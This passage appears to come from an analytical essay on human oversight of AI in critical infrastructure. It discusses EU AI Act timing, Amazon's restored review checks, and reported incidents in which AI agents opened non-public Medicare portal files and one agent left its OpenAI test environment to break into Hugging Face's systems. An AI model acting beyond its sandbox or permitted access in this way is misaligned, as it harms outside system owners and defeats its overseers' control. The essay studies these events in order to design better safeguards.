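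The Act does not forbid direct control. An AI could pick the feeders itself as long as a trained person could intervene, even if a shortage left that person only seconds to do so. The Act may also barely apply to separation. It defines an AI system partly by whether the system infers how to produce its output, which a written load-shedding rule does not do. The rule might therefore fall outside Article 14 even though an AI designed it. The Act's preamble excludes rules that people alone have defined, so it is unclear whether rules written by AI are excluded too. If they are, an operator that wanted to avoid the Act's paperwork would have a reason to prefer separation, but Article 14 would not protect the board's decision to adopt the rule.

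The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026. Under an amendment that took effect in July, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as electricity supply and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards weren't ready, and as part of a package meant to make European companies more competitive. This is a small example of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, a government relaxing a safeguard under economic pressure, and it fits Ammann's view that timely international consensus has become less likely. The duties have not been repealed, though, and if the new dates hold, they will apply to electricity supply and benefits 16 months later than planned.

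### Did Amazon bring people back?

The sceptics expect human checks to disappear, so a company that restored them after an accident would be evidence against this view. Amazon may have done so in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that four serious incidents hit the company's retail website in one week, including one in which shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. An internal document listed changes made with the help of generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents going back months, but someone removed that reference before the managers' meeting about the incidents.

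The Financial Times had also obtained an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* cites the newspaper as reporting that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Roytburg adds that, according to CNBC, Treadwell planned to introduce "controlled friction" when engineers changed the most critical parts of the site.

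Amazon disputes much of this. It told Rogelberg (2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such approval and that none of the incidents involved code written by AI. In its published reply, Amazon says that only one incident involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. Yet Roytburg quotes the company's own explanation that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. So a person stood between the AI and the website, but this didn't help because the person had no better information than the AI.

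The sign-off rule is therefore doubtful evidence that companies restore human checks. Amazon's cloud business is a better-documented example. After a disruption to one of its services in December 2025, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review before anyone gets access to live systems. The company blamed misconfigured access permissions for the disruption and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool.

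Amazon had good reason to act without a law, because it loses sales immediately when its site goes down. A grid operator whose program cuts off a hospital bears much less of the harm, so it may not correct itself as quickly.

It is also unclear how long such checks last. In June, Eric Brandwine of Amazon's security division argued that having a person in the loop isn't necessarily the gold standard, because people are inconsistent and stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports similar views at Google, Microsoft and IBM. Roytburg counts about 30,000 corporate job losses at Amazon between October and January. Hendrycks expects oversight to fade as fewer people review more changes, but the cuts don't show that Amazon lost reviewers in particular.

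Brandwine's criticism applies more strongly to repeated approvals than to a board's yearly decision on a load-shedding rule. But managers may mistake both for the same outdated practice and drop the yearly decision along with the daily approvals.

### When an AI gets access that nobody gave it

Separation can also fail without anyone deciding to give the AI more control. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Opening files is not the same as controlling payments, but if an agent can reach the private parts of a critical system, the system's operator can no longer rely on having kept AI out.

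*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes a larger incident that followed in July, when an AI agent left the environment in which OpenAI was testing its hacking skills and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days. Checking each action for 30 seconds would have taken one person nearly 147 hours.

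DeBardeleben objects to saying that the agent "went rogue". It was still pursuing the task OpenAI had set, and people had made the decisions that allowed the break-in. They had told the system to attempt advanced attacks, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed. None of them had decided to give it any power over Hugging Face.

In the game between two operators, an operator loses separation only by its own choice, so the game doesn't cover cases like the July incident. OpenAI had the agent, but Hugging Face lost control of its systems. The incident would have happened even if Hugging Face had had the strictest policy on AI. Liability might have made OpenAI more careful, but DeBardeleben points out that it affects the AI only through the organisation's choices, and that it mostly matters after an incident unless the organisation builds it into controls beforehand.

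His main proposal is that whatever proposes an action should not be the only thing that approves and audits it. Separation already follows this principle internally, since the AI proposes a rule and people approve it. These incidents show that the relays also have to enforce it against outsiders. Suppose the relays accept a new rule only with two digital signatures, one from the board and one from an independent engineer, and the signing keys are kept on devices with no network connection. An agent that broke into the grid's offices could then read the rule and perhaps draft a replacement, but it couldn't install one without deceiving both signers or finding a flaw in the relays.

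### Is slow adoption enough?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that safety-critical uses will be among the slowest. Errors there have serious consequences, regulators demand evidence, and organisations have to change how they work. They looked at about 50 uses of algorithms that predict what people will do in order to make decisions about them, and found that most were simple statistical models of a kind that had been around for decades.

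They also describe a case of an organisation moving too fast. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting that the doctor already suspected an infection. Failures like this make buyers cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect companies to keep AI under control for commercial as well as legal reasons, because an AI that nobody can control is a poor product.

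Much of the record fits their account. Agents are spreading faster in IT than in manufacturing, finished aviation products still need approval, and Google limited its cooling AI much more tightly than it had to. But the cooling case also shows how much the pace of adoption depends on outside approval. Google owned both the AI and the buildings and needed nobody's permission, and it went from taking the AI's advice to giving it direct control in two years. Reliable cooling is essential to Google's business, so high stakes alone did not make adoption slow.

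The account is weaker where it relies on regulation. In Europe, the main duty of human oversight for high-risk AI doesn't apply yet, and the agencies' guidance for industrial control is voluntary. The strictest protection comes from older rules for particular industries, such as aviation and electricity. Those rules help protect the example grid, but a benefits office may have no equivalent. Robodebt ran for years after officials had reason to know it was unlawful, which suggests that public bodies aren't always slow to adopt harmful automation.

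Slow adoption can also make direct control common eventually. If 3% of operators used direct control today and the share doubled every four years, it would reach 48% after 16 years. Narayanan and Kapoor could call that slow, and the sceptics could still claim to be right. The delay is valuable mainly if people use it to improve the checks and write binding rules. It would be much less valuable if engineers forgot how to design control rules themselves during those 16 years.

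Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about organisations that decide to adopt AI, so it has little bearing on the break-ins at the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, which didn't depend on the systems' owners adopting anything. They do favour making society more resilient to failures and misuse of AI, and these incidents are a good reason to agree with them. But that resilience depends on how fast the most capable agents improve, and these agents can improve much faster than power companies buy new equipment.

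### Finding out whether competition is the cause

CISA and its partners already advise operators to keep an inventory of their AI components. Regulators could collect these inventories every year and ask whether each component can change what a running system does without a human decision, and within what limits. The limits matter because a yes-or-no count would have missed any widening of those on Google's cooling AI after 2018. A few years of this data would show whether direct control is spreading in critical systems, which general surveys can't show.

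Researchers could test whether competition is responsible by comparing similar power stations under different rules. In some American states, power stations compete to sell electricity, while in others most belong to regulated monopolies. Suppose 5% of the stations in each group let an AI choose live actions today, and five years later 35% of the competing stations and 10% of the others do. Competition would then probably explain most of the 25-point difference, provided the stations were alike in age, size and fuel. If both groups reached 35%, the cause would probably be something they share, such as the wish for less work that Google's staff expressed. Strict liability could still help in that case, but shielding operators from rivals would not.

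The new European dates offer another test of the sceptics' view. If the duties apply in December 2027 and an authority then stops an operator from using an AI that its staff can't oversee, the sceptics will have to explain why competition didn't prevent that enforcement. A second postponement on grounds of competitiveness would support their view.

Restored checks need testing after the memory of the accident has faded. Amazon could publish how many requests for access to live systems its reviewers refuse and how long they spend on each request, both in the first month and after two years. Security teams could also plant a harmless marker file in a closed part of a critical system and record whether any AI agent opens it and how soon the operator notices. If operators usually learn of such access from someone else, they don't know whether their systems are still separate from AI, even if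 their inventories list them as separate.
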